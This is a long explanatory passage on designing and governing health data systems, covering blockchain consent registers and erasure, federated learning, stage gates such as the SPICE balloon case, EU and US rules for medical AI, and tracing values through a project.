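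Off-chain storage lets the hospital correct and delete records in the ordinary way, but it also gives the hospital a second system to protect. If the hospital loses its database, the hashes on the ledger can't restore the records. Whoever runs the database can also read or copy it without leaving a trace on the ledger, unless the hospital finds a way to force every request through the ledger first.

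Some designs put encrypted records on the ledger and delete the decryption key when a patient asks for erasure. This is quick and doesn't require anyone to track down every copy, but it fails if somebody has kept the key or later breaks the cipher. The EDPB counts an encrypted record as personal data and advises against putting one on a ledger. Deleting an off-chain record is safer, provided the hospital also deletes it from the backups.

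Patients who hold their own keys don't have to rely on the hospital to record their decisions honestly, but they may lose the keys. A reset desk could restore access, but its staff could get into every account. Software can instead split a recovery key into three shares, any two of which restore it. Taking over an account would then require two employees, but a patient may have to wait until two are available. Whichever method the team chooses, the team could require that a patient without a phone or key be able to withdraw the same day by calling the family doctor.

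The members also need to agree on how to change the rules. Requiring all three votes for every change would let the care home block an urgent security repair, while requiring only two would let the hospital and the practice open the register to an insurer over the care home's objection. They could allow two votes for repairs and require all three for any change that lets new people read the data. The EDPB wants such procedures in writing, along with an emergency plan for replacing faulty algorithms. Under any of these arrangements, patients can vote only if the members give them that right.

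### A consent register, field by field

In this invented example, the three organisations use a permissioned ledger to record which patients let researchers use their medical records. At a hospital appointment in March, a patient called Ruth agrees to join study 14, on heart failure. In June she withdraws at her family doctor's practice, and later asks for erasure.

When Ruth agrees, the hospital's own database stores her name, her signed form and the link between her name and a random code. The ledger gets an entry with six fields. When she withdraws, the practice adds a second entry, and the first one stays.

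| Field on the ledger | When Ruth agrees | When she withdraws | Can it still point to her after erasure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient code | A random code for this study only | The same code | Only if somebody has kept the link |
| Study | 14 | 14 | Not alone, but anyone who finds her entry can guess her illness |
| Decision | Yes | No | Not alone, but it shows that she changed her mind |
| Fingerprint | A keyed hash of the signed form | A keyed hash of her request | Only if somebody has kept the secret key and can obtain or guess the document |
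| Time | 3 March, 10:40 | 9 June, 16:15 | Yes, if somebody knows when she was there |
| Signature | The hospital's | The practice's | It narrows the search to their patients |

The code has to be random rather than a hash of Ruth's patient number. A hash looks random, and nobody has to store a link, but if patient numbers have nine digits, there are only a billion of them, and one graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Anyone with a copy of the ledger could then match every code to a number.

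The fingerprint has a similar weakness if the form contains only a name, a date and a tick. A keyed hash mixes in a long secret, so guessing the form's contents isn't enough to reproduce the fingerprint. The EDPB's advice on keyed hashes is not quite consistent. It recommends them as one way to prove that a document exists, but later advises against recording hashed personal data because erasure becomes difficult.

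Ruth's withdrawal entry does not by itself stop anyone from using her records. The hospital's software has to detect the entry and block new requests, and somebody has to tell the researchers who already have copies. Published designs tend to neglect these steps. *Blockchain-Based Dynamic and Revocable Consent for Secondary Health Data Use* (Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies. Only five described any way to carry a withdrawal beyond the ledger, and none measured how long it took. The 55 include reviews and surveys, so the share among actual systems is higher than five in 55. A patient would reasonably want to know whether a withdrawal takes effect within a minute or within a month, and a team can set a limit and test it.

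When Ruth asks for erasure, the hospital deletes her form, the secret keys and every copy of the link to her code, but leaves the ledger entries in place. The team should not add an entry marked "erased", which would only give an observer more information. If consent was the legal basis for storing the data, the EDPB expects the hospital to delete or anonymise the data when Ruth withdraws consent, without waiting for a separate request.

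Ruth may still be identifiable from the time. Suppose that the register receives 500 agreements a year, spread evenly over 2,000 clinic hours, and that a receptionist knows Ruth signed something between 10 and 11 on 3 March. The chance that nobody else agreed in that hour is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{499} \approx 78\%$$

The receptionist can therefore probably pick out her entry and see which study she joined. If the ledger shows only the date, and the clinic is open 250 days a year, the chance falls to about 14%. If the members collect the entries and add them once a month in random order, the chance is practically zero.

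Withdrawals are rarer, so they are harder to hide. With 12 a year, Ruth's withdrawal has about a 38% chance of being the only one in its month, and it carries the same code as her agreement. Monthly batches also leave the ledger out of date, so the organisations would need another system to act on withdrawals at once.

Successful erasure also removes evidence. Once nobody can connect the entries with Ruth, nobody can use them to prove that she agreed, or that the hospital kept using her records after she refused. A dishonest hospital could invent an erasure request to get rid of that evidence. The members could require a second organisation to confirm each request with the patient before erasing anything.

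### The same register in a database

The hospital could instead keep the whole register in an ordinary database and, as with the access log, send the others a hash every night. To allow for erasure, its software would make a fingerprint of every entry, using a separate key for each, and compute the hash from the fingerprints. If Ruth asks for erasure, the hospital deletes her entry and its key but keeps the fingerprint, so the others can still check the remaining entries.

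| What the organisations need | Shared ledger | Database with nightly hashes |
|---|---|---|
| To detect a secret change | They compare copies | They compare hashes |
| To see what the entry was before the change | The other copies show it | They need a backup that the hospital can't alter |
| To stop members' staff from browsing | They need access rules or encryption | The other two never receive the entries |
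| To erase a patient's entry | The entry stays and the link goes | The entry goes and a fingerprint stays |
| To record a withdrawal if the hospital won't | The practice adds it | The practice needs another route |

The database is better for confidentiality and erasure, and almost certainly cheaper. The best argument for the ledger, in the last row, is that the practice can record a withdrawal without the hospital's permission. This helps if patients have reason to fear that the hospital will ignore withdrawals. But a signed receipt, with a copy at the practice, would provide much of the same protection.

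### Dwarna, a consent portal in Malta

The Malta Biobank at the University of Malta stores blood, tissue and DNA samples for research. *Dwarna* (Maltese for "about us") describes a prototype portal for dynamic consent, in which donors decide about each new study instead of signing one broad permission (Mamo, Martin and colleagues, 2019).

A donor first visits the biobank, discusses the arrangement with the manager, signs a form and gives a sample. The donor then uses the portal to read about studies and join or leave them. Before each change, the donor has to pass a short quiz on what the decision involves and on donors' rights.

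The permissioned ledger records a yes or no, the study's code, the time and a random identifier for the donor. The identifier is different for each study, so someone who works out that a donor joined one study doesn't learn about the others. A separate database links these identifiers to the donor's pseudonym, and the biobank keeps a paper list connecting pseudonyms to real names. For erasure, the biobank deletes the donor's records from the database, which breaks the link to the ledger.

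This careful design deals with several of the problems in Ruth's register. But Mamo and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that erased donors' entries become unreachable even to someone with outside knowledge. The study's code and the time remain, and in a country as small as Malta, these might be enough for such a person to work out whose entry it is.

The portal also stores the credentials that donors use to sign their decisions. A donor who forgets a password can therefore still withdraw, but somebody who took control of the portal might be able to sign for donors. Responsibility is clear, since the biobank's manager is also the data controller. However, the project itself hosts the ledger, so donors must trust the biobank not to replace it. Mamo and colleagues acknowledge that a private ledger is more centralised, and suggest sharing it with other biobanks in future.

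*Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* criticises Dwarna for reducing consent to a yes-or-no choice. A donor can refuse a study but can't, for example, join it on condition that no company sees the data. Withdrawal also applies only to future use, so researchers can keep using data they have already processed.

The University of Malta (2023) has since set out to recruit a nationally representative group of donors under the name DwarnaBio. The Malta Independent (2023) reported that the project officially launched on 22 June that year, that the portal was one of its main products, and that participants were already showing interest. The launch shows that the biobank wanted dynamic consent, but not that donors needed a ledger to get it.

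### Smart contracts and federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital starts from the same weights, adjusts them using its own patients' data and sends back only the new weights. A coordinator then averages them:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{(k)}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{(k)}$ are the weights from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is the number of records it used, and $n$ is the total. The hospitals repeat this for many rounds.

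*Patient-centric federated learning* (2025) argues that federated learning systems respect the wishes of institutions more than those of patients. A patient who objects to giving mental health records to a neurotechnology company may object just as much if the company receives only what a model learned from those records.

The paper proposes that patients set their preferences through an app or on paper, as broadly or narrowly as they like. A smart contract stores these preferences and controls access to the encrypted records at each hospital. When a researcher submits a model for training, the software uses only data from patients whose preferences allow that use. The ledger records each training round, so auditors can check it and patients can see which studies used their data.

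This would give patients far more information than a broad consent form does. The paper argues that the proposal is technically feasible but reports no trial with patients. It also raises good objections to the proposal. Many patients may not want to make these decisions or feel able to, and some scholars consider health data a common resource that individuals shouldn't control alone.

Withdrawal is the hardest part. If Ruth withdraws after round 10, the smart contract can leave her out of round 11, but round 11 starts from weights that her data helped to set. *Integration of Federated Learning and Blockchain in Health Care* (2026) confirms that a withdrawal on the ledger can't remove earlier contributions, and suggests "unlearning" methods that retrain the model efficiently without the patient's data. The hospitals would have to decide in advance whether to pay for that, and should tell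 patients their decision in the consent form.

Keeping records at their original institutions does not exempt federated learning from privacy law. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* (2025) describes a European pilot whose partners treated the information they exchanged as pseudonymised, not anonymous, and gave it the same protection as ordinary shared data.

### Can a coded rule capture informed consent?

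Friedman and her colleagues applied six conditions for informed consent to web browsers. A smart contract deals mainly with one of them, agreement, which it can record and act on. It can't establish that a patient understood the form, or that her son wasn't pressuring her when she agreed. If she develops dementia, the contract will keep applying her last answer until somebody changes it.

Other parts of a system can help with the remaining conditions. Dwarna's quiz tests comprehension, although donors who take it before every decision may start answering by rote. Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, propose combining a ledger with language models that communicate with donors. Donors could then ask questions that no leaflet covers, but a fluent answer can be wrong or slanted towards taking part. Only 11 of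 the studies reviewed by Phuyal and colleagues formally tested whether people could use or would accept a system, and many designs required patients to handle cryptographic keys.

Even when a patient has consented, someone has to interpret what the consent covers. Suppose Ruth allows "heart research, but not by companies", and a university applies to use her records in a study funded by a drug company. The smart contract only compares labels, so its result depends on whether the study has been labelled "university" or "company". Whoever chooses the label makes the ethical decision, and Ruth may never know about it.

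Supporters can answer that staff misread paper forms too, and that a program will enforce a refusal even when a manager is in a hurry. Automatic enforcement is an advantage when the refusal is clear. A team could let the contract block research automatically but have a person review any approval that depends on a doubtful label. The GDPR also gives people a right to human intervention in some automatic decisions by smart contracts, and the EDPB wants patients to be able to contest such a decision even after the contract has run.

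In the EU, a consent register may also record the wrong information. Phuyal and colleagues explain that the European Health Data Space allows some reuse of health data on legal grounds other than consent, subject to a right to opt out. A ledger that requires consent for every use of a record would not match those rules. To match them, it would have to record opt-outs and connect to the national systems that handle them.

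### When a cipher weakens

Encrypted medical records on a ledger may become readable years later if the cipher weakens. A hospital can re-encrypt its own database with a stronger cipher and delete the old version. Members of a ledger can add a newly encrypted copy, but the old one stays, and a former member may have kept it too. An attacker who can break the old cipher can read that copy even if its key was deleted years ago.

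A 20-year-old diagnosed with schizophrenia may want to keep the diagnosis private for another 60 years, but encryption can be broken much sooner than that. The US government adopted the DES cipher as a standard in 1977, and by 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine that broke it in less than three days.

AI may shorten such periods. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher, though the attack did not affect any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.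 Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

The statement mentions neither specific algorithms nor health ledgers, so a team can't tell from it whether its own ledger is at risk. The team can list every algorithm the ledger uses, what each one protects and who could replace it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) already expects organisations to assess how long their encryption will last, during design and at intervals afterwards.

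The list matters because some failures are easier to repair than others. If a signature method weakens, the members can switch to a new one and use it to sign a hash of the existing ledger before anyone can forge old entries. Replacing a failed cipher, however, can't undo the disclosure of records that people have already read.

A ledger can avoid this danger by holding commitments in place of encrypted records. A commitment fixes a piece of information without revealing it. In a well-known version, the Pedersen commitment, the software computes

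$$C = g^m h^r$$

where $m$ is the information as a number, $r$ is a random secret, and $g$ and $h$ are public values in a form of arithmetic where powers are easy to compute but hard to undo. For every possible $m$, some $r$ gives the same $C$. Once the hospital has deleted $m$ and $r$, nobody can recover the information from $C$, however powerful their computer.

The proof is the weak point, because someone who learned to reverse the exponentiation could claim that a commitment to "yes" had been a commitment to "no". The patient's answer would stay secret, but an auditor could no longer rely on the record. The members could prepare for this by renewing the commitments for current entries under a newer method while the old one is still secure.

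## Deciding when to continue, change or stop a project

A team can write good requirements and still discover halfway through a trial that the project was a mistake. Responsiveness to such a discovery, or to a change in circumstances or people's values, requires someone with the authority to change the project's course and the means to carry out the change. A project manager who can report concerns but can't delay the launch lacks both the authority and the means to respond.

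Stage gates are a way to settle in advance who has the authority to continue, change or stop a project. Companies have long used them in product development, mostly to check that a product works and will sell before they spend more on it. Stilgoe and colleagues tried out a gate that also covered a project's purpose and the public's concerns.

### The SPICE balloon

Much of the framework grew out of a geoengineering project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). British researchers wanted to know whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, much as a large volcanic eruption does. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the engineers also planned an outdoor test. They would fly a balloon on a one-kilometre hose and pump water up the hose. According to The Engineer's *Cancellation for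 field study in climate change project*, the team wanted data for computer models of how a full-sized balloon would behave in high winds at an altitude of 20 kilometres.

The water could not have affected the climate. Critics were more worried about what the test might lead to, and the research councils that had funded SPICE made the flight conditional on a stage gate. An independent panel judged how the team had responded to a set of criteria, then advised the councils whether to let the test go ahead, and on what conditions (Fondazione Bassetti, 2013). Macnaghten, one of the framework's three creators, chaired the panel, which reached its findings in June 2011.

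| What the SPICE team had to show | The panel's finding |
|---|---|
| It had identified and managed the risks, and they were acceptable | Passed |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| It would communicate the project's nature and purpose clearly | More work needed |
| It had described possible applications and impacts, and had ways to review them | More work needed |
| It had ways to find out what the public and other interested parties thought | More work needed |

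The councils postponed the balloon test so that the team could work on the last three criteria. An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two, and the balloon would have flown. Environmental groups were calling for the test to be cancelled at the time.

Then a patent application came to light that described the technology for delivering the particles and had been filed before SPICE was proposed. This was awkward because, as elEconomista reported in 2012, UK funding bodies require applicants to declare potential conflicts of interest. In May 2012 the lead scientist, Matt Watson, announced that the team had called off the test. He said the reasons were complex and related to governance, intellectual property and public engagement. In his personal view, even "a benign 1/20 scale model feels somewhat premature" when no rules exist for such experiments. The laboratory and computer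 work continued.

Stilgoe and colleagues have reservations about the case. The gate came after the councils had committed the money, so the panel could not ask whether the project deserved funding. The SPICE team also made the final decision itself, so nobody knows whether the councils would have stopped the balloon flight if the team had wanted to go ahead.

It is also hard to say how much the gate contributed. None of the five criteria covers who owns the technology, and the patent might have come to light without a panel. The delay probably mattered most, because it gave the researchers time to have second thoughts before the flight. A supporter of the test could fairly object that the gate prevented a harmless experiment from producing useful data, but the test was a step towards a full-sized system, so questions about that system were relevant. This is only one case, reported by people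 who helped to run the gate.

### Gates for a hospital AI system

A hospital can learn from both reservations by placing the first gate before it commits money and having someone outside the project make the decision. The gates below are invented examples for the hospital group's ward software. In a silent trial, the software scores current patients but staff don't see the results.

| Gate | Evidence | Who decides | Grounds for stopping |
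|---|---|---|---|
| Before the team uses patient data | A written purpose, a comparison with hiring night nurses, the list of affected groups, and a legal basis for using the records | The hospital board, after hearing from the patient council | Nurses would do as much good for the same money, or the team can't answer a serious objection from patients |
| Before the silent trial | Results on old ward records, overall and for each group | A clinical safety committee that includes former patients | The software finds fewer than 80% of deteriorating patients, or fewer than 75% in a group large enough to test |
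| Before live use | Results of the silent trial, a rehearsal with night staff, a signed minimum staffing level, and a working off switch | The medical director and the chief nurse, either of whom can refuse | There are more than 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients, or nobody is free to answer alerts at night |
| Review after six months, then every year | Response rates, missed patients, cardiac arrests, complaints and staffing | A panel of people who neither bought nor sold the software | Nurses ignore too many alerts, performance falls below the earlier limits, or the ward has dropped below its minimum staffing |

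During the silent trial, the software will on some nights flag a patient who really is getting worse, and nobody will act on it. This is usually ethically acceptable because the patient still gets ordinary care and the hospital doesn't yet know whether the score is reliable. Ignoring a very high score is much harder to defend, though, if a researcher sees it as it arrives. The team should either keep the scores hidden until the trial ends or decide beforehand when the researcher must call a nurse.

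The last gate needs the most thought, because a year of live use often isn't enough to show whether the software helps. Suppose the wards normally have 20 cardiac arrests a year, and have 15 in the first year with the software. If the software made no difference and arrests occurred independently, there would still be about a 16% chance of 15 or fewer arrests and about the same chance of 25 or more, so the panel could conclude little from either result.

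The decision then depends on whether the default is to keep the software unless it proves harmful or to stop using it unless it proves helpful. Hospitals seldom write this default down, and in practice the first applies because continuing requires no decision. A team could choose the second for the first year and allow a single extension, perhaps with more wards to make the figures more informative.

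### Taking a system out of use

Problems may arise before the annual review. The laboratory may change a blood test, the vendor may update the software, or the software may miss several patients in one week. The hospital can list such events in advance and review the project immediately if one occurs. Someone on duty at night must also be able to turn the alerts off without first reaching the vendor.

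The hospital could stop using the software for only some patients. If it works badly for patients with dementia, for example, nurses could go back to checking them more often. But if a ward has cut staff or let the old routine lapse, turning the software off may be more dangerous than leaving it on. The minimum staffing level at the third gate therefore also protects the hospital's ability to stop using the software.

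When a hospital withdraws a system, some people will miss it, and others may have come to depend on it. Carers protested, for example, when researchers removed their night monitor. The hospital should therefore decide before launch who will tell patients about a withdrawal and what they will get instead. A health ledger is harder to withdraw because its members can stop adding entries but can't easily take back what they have already shared, so the gate before launch matters more.

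### Legal gates in the European Union

Medical software already has to pass some checks by law. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosis, treatment or similar medical purposes. The European Commission describes the regulation's class I devices as low risk, classes IIa and IIb as medium risk, and class III as high risk. Before selling most devices above class I, the manufacturer must have them assessed by a notified body, an organisation authorised by a national authority to check products. Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents.

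The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a law firm's briefing, explains that medical AI is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party assessment. That covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, almost certainly including the ward software. The duties include data quality, risk management, human oversight, logging, accuracy and monitoring after sale.

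These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The law's stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities are not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A hospital buying medical AI in December 2026 can therefore expect a device certificate but not proof of compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements.

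If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may include some public hospitals' software. The exemption spares manufacturers from redoing work on products that doctors already use, but it also gives them a reason to leave designs unchanged. A vendor that discovers its software misses patients with dementia might lose the exemption and have to meet every requirement if it redesigns the model to fix the problem.

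The amendment makes one of the hospital's own gates easier to pass. It allows organisations that use high-risk AI, as well as those that make it, to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Under strict safeguards, a hospital could therefore use data on patients' ethnicity to check whether the software works equally well across ethnic groups.

The larger dispute is over whether medical AI should face two sets of rules. During negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the Act, where product law would set most of the requirements. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* makes the manufacturers' case with the example of software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR, so the paper argues that a separate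 procedure for the AI would duplicate this work without adding a useful check. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that the systems would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful duties that go with it. The final law moved only machinery to Section B. It also lets the Commission waive particular requirements where device law protects people equally well.

Manufacturers are right that nobody benefits from proving the same thing twice. But the MDR was not written with biased training data in mind, and its general duty to show that a device is safe doesn't guarantee a test for each group of patients. Whether a single procedure would be enough depends on how much of the AI Act it copies.

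That question is open again because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to revise the MDR and the parallel regulation on diagnostic tests. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal. TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act, although its members have a commercial interest in more testing. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states' governments must also agree before the law changes.

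The same proposal would remove a scheduled review. Manufacturers currently have to renew a device's certificate at least every five years, but Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the Commission wants to end these fixed cycles. The present rule is a weak safeguard for an AI model whose performance may fall within months. Continuous monitoring would be better if somebody reads the results and can act on them, whereas a fixed renewal date at least forces someone to review the device.

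### Changes to AI devices in the United States

US law deals more directly with models that change after approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally must review a device again after a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is slow for a vendor that wants to retrain a model twice a year. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI.

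A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how they will be made and tested, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the ward software, a plan might allow retraining on recent records if the new version still finds 80% of deteriorating patients in a fixed test. The plan could not cover turning the software into a tool for rationing intensive care, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

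Such a plan serves responsiveness by making it easier to fix a model that has gone wrong. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes the provider planned and documented from the start. But the FDA and the manufacturer agree on the plan, possibly without input from the nurses who will work with the new version. A hospital can make up for this by requiring in its contract notice of each update and time to test it on its own patients.

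Some US decision support software is exempt from FDA review. Since 2016, certain software for clinicians has not counted as a device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law therefore allows an explanation to replace FDA review. This makes sense for a drug interaction warning that a pharmacist can look up, but less sense for a tired doctor at 3 a.m. who has no time to check the reasoning.

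### Questions the law leaves out

Setting the invented gates beside the nearest European checks shows how much remains for the hospital to decide.

| Hospital's gate | Nearest legal check | Left to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before the team uses patient data | Data protection law requires a legal basis and often an impact assessment | Whether the project is a good use of money |
| Before the silent trial | Research ethics review, and sometimes the device rules on clinical studies | Which groups of patients to test separately |
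| Before live use | A notified body assesses the manufacturer's product | Whether this ward can answer the alerts |
| Review | The manufacturer monitors the device and reports serious incidents | Whether managers have used the software to cut staff |

Device law requires a manufacturer to show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, but the manufacturer defines the intended purpose, and the notified body judges the device against that purpose. Nobody in this process compares the software with hiring two more night nurses, asks patients whether they want a computer to score them, or finds out who will gain from the sale. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but this duty does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

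These omissions are partly deliberate. A notified body has no mandate to decide how a hospital spends its budget, and few people would want it to have one. But a manager who says that the software "has been approved" may give the impression that someone has considered these questions.

### Why institutions carry on

A hospital may have clear decision points and good evidence and still fail to stop a project when it should. The most obvious reason is commercial incentives, since a vendor earns nothing by advising a hospital to hire nurses instead of buying its product. The philosophers Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens argued in 2015 that the openness responsible innovation calls for is unrealistic in business, because companies compete partly by knowing things that others don't. A vendor may well have seen its model fail at another hospital and have good commercial reasons not to disclose it.

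Public buyers have some power to change this. All 18 digital health firms in *Responsible impact and the reinforcement of responsible innovation* had close ties to public bodies, which such firms rely on for advice, grants, governance or sales. The innovator at the British university group that tracked its effects on society estimated bringing in about £32 million over a career, and the researchers suggest that funders should reward such practice. That might work, but the researchers relied mostly on what founders and senior staff said about themselves. Paying for evidence of responsibility would also encourage firms to write persuasive reports, whether or not they act more responsibly.

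Contracts can make a project expensive to stop, and managers may be embarrassed to abandon one after spending money on it. In an invented example, the hospital group has spent £2 million on its software. Finishing the project will cost another £600,000, and managers now expect only £400,000 worth of benefits from it. The £2 million is a sunk cost, which they can't recover whatever they decide, so they should compare only the remaining cost and benefit. They should therefore stop, which leaves the group £200,000 better off than finishing. The manager who approved the spending may still prefer to continue, because stopping means explaining the loss to the board this year, while a disappointing system can run for years without anyone having to explain it.

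Now suppose that the contract includes a £300,000 cancellation fee. Finishing has a net cost of £200,000, so it is now cheaper than stopping, even though the system isn't worth finishing. A hospital can avoid this by negotiating a contract that ties payments and cancellation rights to the gates. It should also avoid scheduling the vendor's largest payment for launch, since that would give the vendor a strong reason to rush the preceding gate. These terms may raise the price, but they make it easier for the hospital to change or stop the project later.

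The people who learn that a system should change often don't decide whether to use it. *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures* (Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on value-sensitive design (VSD) and public governance, and concludes that VSD is good at revealing conflicts between values but offers no procedure for making and justifying binding decisions about deployment. These decisions include whether the system should act automatically, whether a person should assess each case, what extra safeguards it needs, and whether anyone should use it at all.

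They also draw on what the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. In a shared health record, for example, engineers write the access rules, three organisations approve them, and a ministry pays. If a patient's psychiatric history reaches the wrong reader, each of them could give the patient a reasonable explanation without apologising.

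Van de Wal and colleagues write about government data sharing, but their argument also applies to hospitals. They propose adding a normative framework for deployment decisions, though they argue only that it is needed and do not test a solution. Clear norms would make a bad decision easier to challenge, but they would not give a designer any power over a finance director. The hospital would still have to name the person who decides and publish the reasons for the decision.

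### RRI in European funding after Horizon 2020

Research funders are better placed than designers to stop a project, since they can refuse to pay for it. The European Union's experience shows how hard it is to keep a funder interested in responsible research and innovation (RRI). RRI was a theme across the whole Horizon 2020 programme, which ran from 2014 to 2020. It also had a dedicated funding line, Science with and for Society, which had about €460 million of the programme's nearly €80 billion.

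*An unfinished journey?* (2021), by three of RRI's founders, Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, describes how the Commission came to frame the original vision around five "keys": gender, open access, science communication, ethics and public engagement. Each key is worthwhile and fairly easy to report on, but together they left out much of what makes the 2013 framework distinctive, including responsiveness. A project could publish its papers openly, appoint women to its board and hold a public event without reconsidering its purpose.

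In *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values* (2020), Novitzky and colleagues found that Horizon 2020 had not consistently integrated even the keys, such as ethics and public engagement. The sociologist Michiel van Oudheusden had argued in 2014 that advocates of responsible innovation paid too little attention to politics and power. His criticism seems right about the Commission, which could invite citizens to discuss research while keeping control of the budget and the calls for proposals.

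Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, has no separate successor to Science with and for Society. The term RRI survives in the programme's founding regulation, and some of the work has continued under other headings, such as open science and citizen engagement. Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten considered open science as one place where RRI might have a future, and their paper's title suggests that they did not think RRI was over. Their optimism about openness is reasonable, but open science mostly concerns how researchers share their work. A hospital can share its data and code for a system even if it never needed the system.

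A medical AI team that applies to Horizon Europe has to explain its open science practices, consider sex and gender in its research where relevant, and complete an ethics self-assessment, but it does not have to say what would make it stop the project. In Britain, the engineering research council that helped fund SPICE adopted its own version of the responsible innovation framework in 2013. The council expects researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act, but most projects do not face a panel like the one that delayed SPICE's balloon test.

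## Judging whether the work was done and whether it helped

When no outside panel reviews a project, the hospital often has only the team's own account of how it handled people's values. That account can list a dozen values and several workshops even if none of them changed the software. Someone outside the team, perhaps from another hospital, can check the account by picking one value and following it through the project.

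### Following one value

The assessor should choose the value, because the team would choose its best example. The team then has to show who voiced the value, which requirement came from it, which feature meets that requirement, and what measurement shows the feature works. In this invented example, an assessor of the hospital group's ward software has picked calmness.

| Link | What the team should be able to show | What a break looks like |
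|---|---|---|
| The people who voiced it | Notes from interviews with night nurses and patients | The team copied "calmness" from VSD's list and asked nobody about it |
| The requirement | A limit of 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and a record of who agreed to it | Patients complained about noise at night, but no requirement mentions noise |
| The feature | The alert setting now in use, and the test in which it stayed within the limit | The vendor has changed the setting since the test |
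| The measurement | Monthly counts of false alarms, and what nurses and patients say about their nights | The hospital counts alerts but doesn't record which ones were false |

If the first link is broken, the team is guessing what people on the ward mean by calmness, though it may still be a good value. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes two groups of students who analysed a system for tracking older customers' location in a clothes shop. One group had read a list of values beforehand and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. The other group hadn't read the list and went to the shop to talk to customers, who cared most about getting help. The groups differed in two ways, so the list may not have caused the different results. Still, an assessor who saw only the word "privacy" in a report couldn't tell whether any customer had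 mentioned it.

A break at the second link means the team heard a concern but lost it while writing requirements. A break at the third means the requirement was written but never implemented. A break at the last link is easy to miss because all the earlier work looks finished. Phuyal and colleagues found this break in consent ledgers, where nobody had measured how long a withdrawal of consent took to reach researchers.

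The assessor should follow more than one value. If a team lists ten values and three of the trails are broken, an assessor who follows two of the ten at random has a

$$\frac{7}{10}\times\frac{6}{9}\approx 47\%$$

chance of finding nothing wrong. Following five brings this down to about 8%. The assessor should also pick a few complaints from the interview notes and trace those forward, because a value that never reached the team's list has no trail to follow.

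After finishing the software, a team can write the entire record of how a value shaped it, though dated drafts make this harder to do convincingly. A reviewer can also ask what the team did differently because of the value, and how much money, time or accuracy it gave up as a result.

For the responsible innovation framework, the assessor can pick an objection to the project and look for the decision made in response, for instance in the minutes of a stage-gate meeting. If the only response to every objection was a better leaflet, the project probably wasn't very responsive.

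Even a complete trail shows only that the team did the work. A team could document every step and still build a system that gave the nurses the access they wanted to their neighbours' records.

### IEEE Standard 7000

IEEE, an international association of engineers, approved the IEEE 7000 standard in June 2021. It calls for much the same paper trail and is meant for organisations of all sizes (IEEE, 2021). The international edition is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

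An organisation that follows the standard first describes the system and the setting where people will use it. It then collects and ranks the values of the people affected, turns those values into requirements, and designs the system around the risk of failing to meet those requirements. A fifth process covers transparency, so that outsiders can see what the organisation did.

Spiekermann and Winkler explain how a team keeps the trail in a document called the Value Register. An entry begins with a core value, such as calmness, and a value quality, the specific form that value takes in this setting, such as unbroken sleep. From this pair the team writes an ethical value requirement, preferably with a testable threshold. The team then asks what could stop the system from meeting the requirement and adds a control against each threat. Numbers link the entries. Later, the team records whether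 people got the planned benefit.

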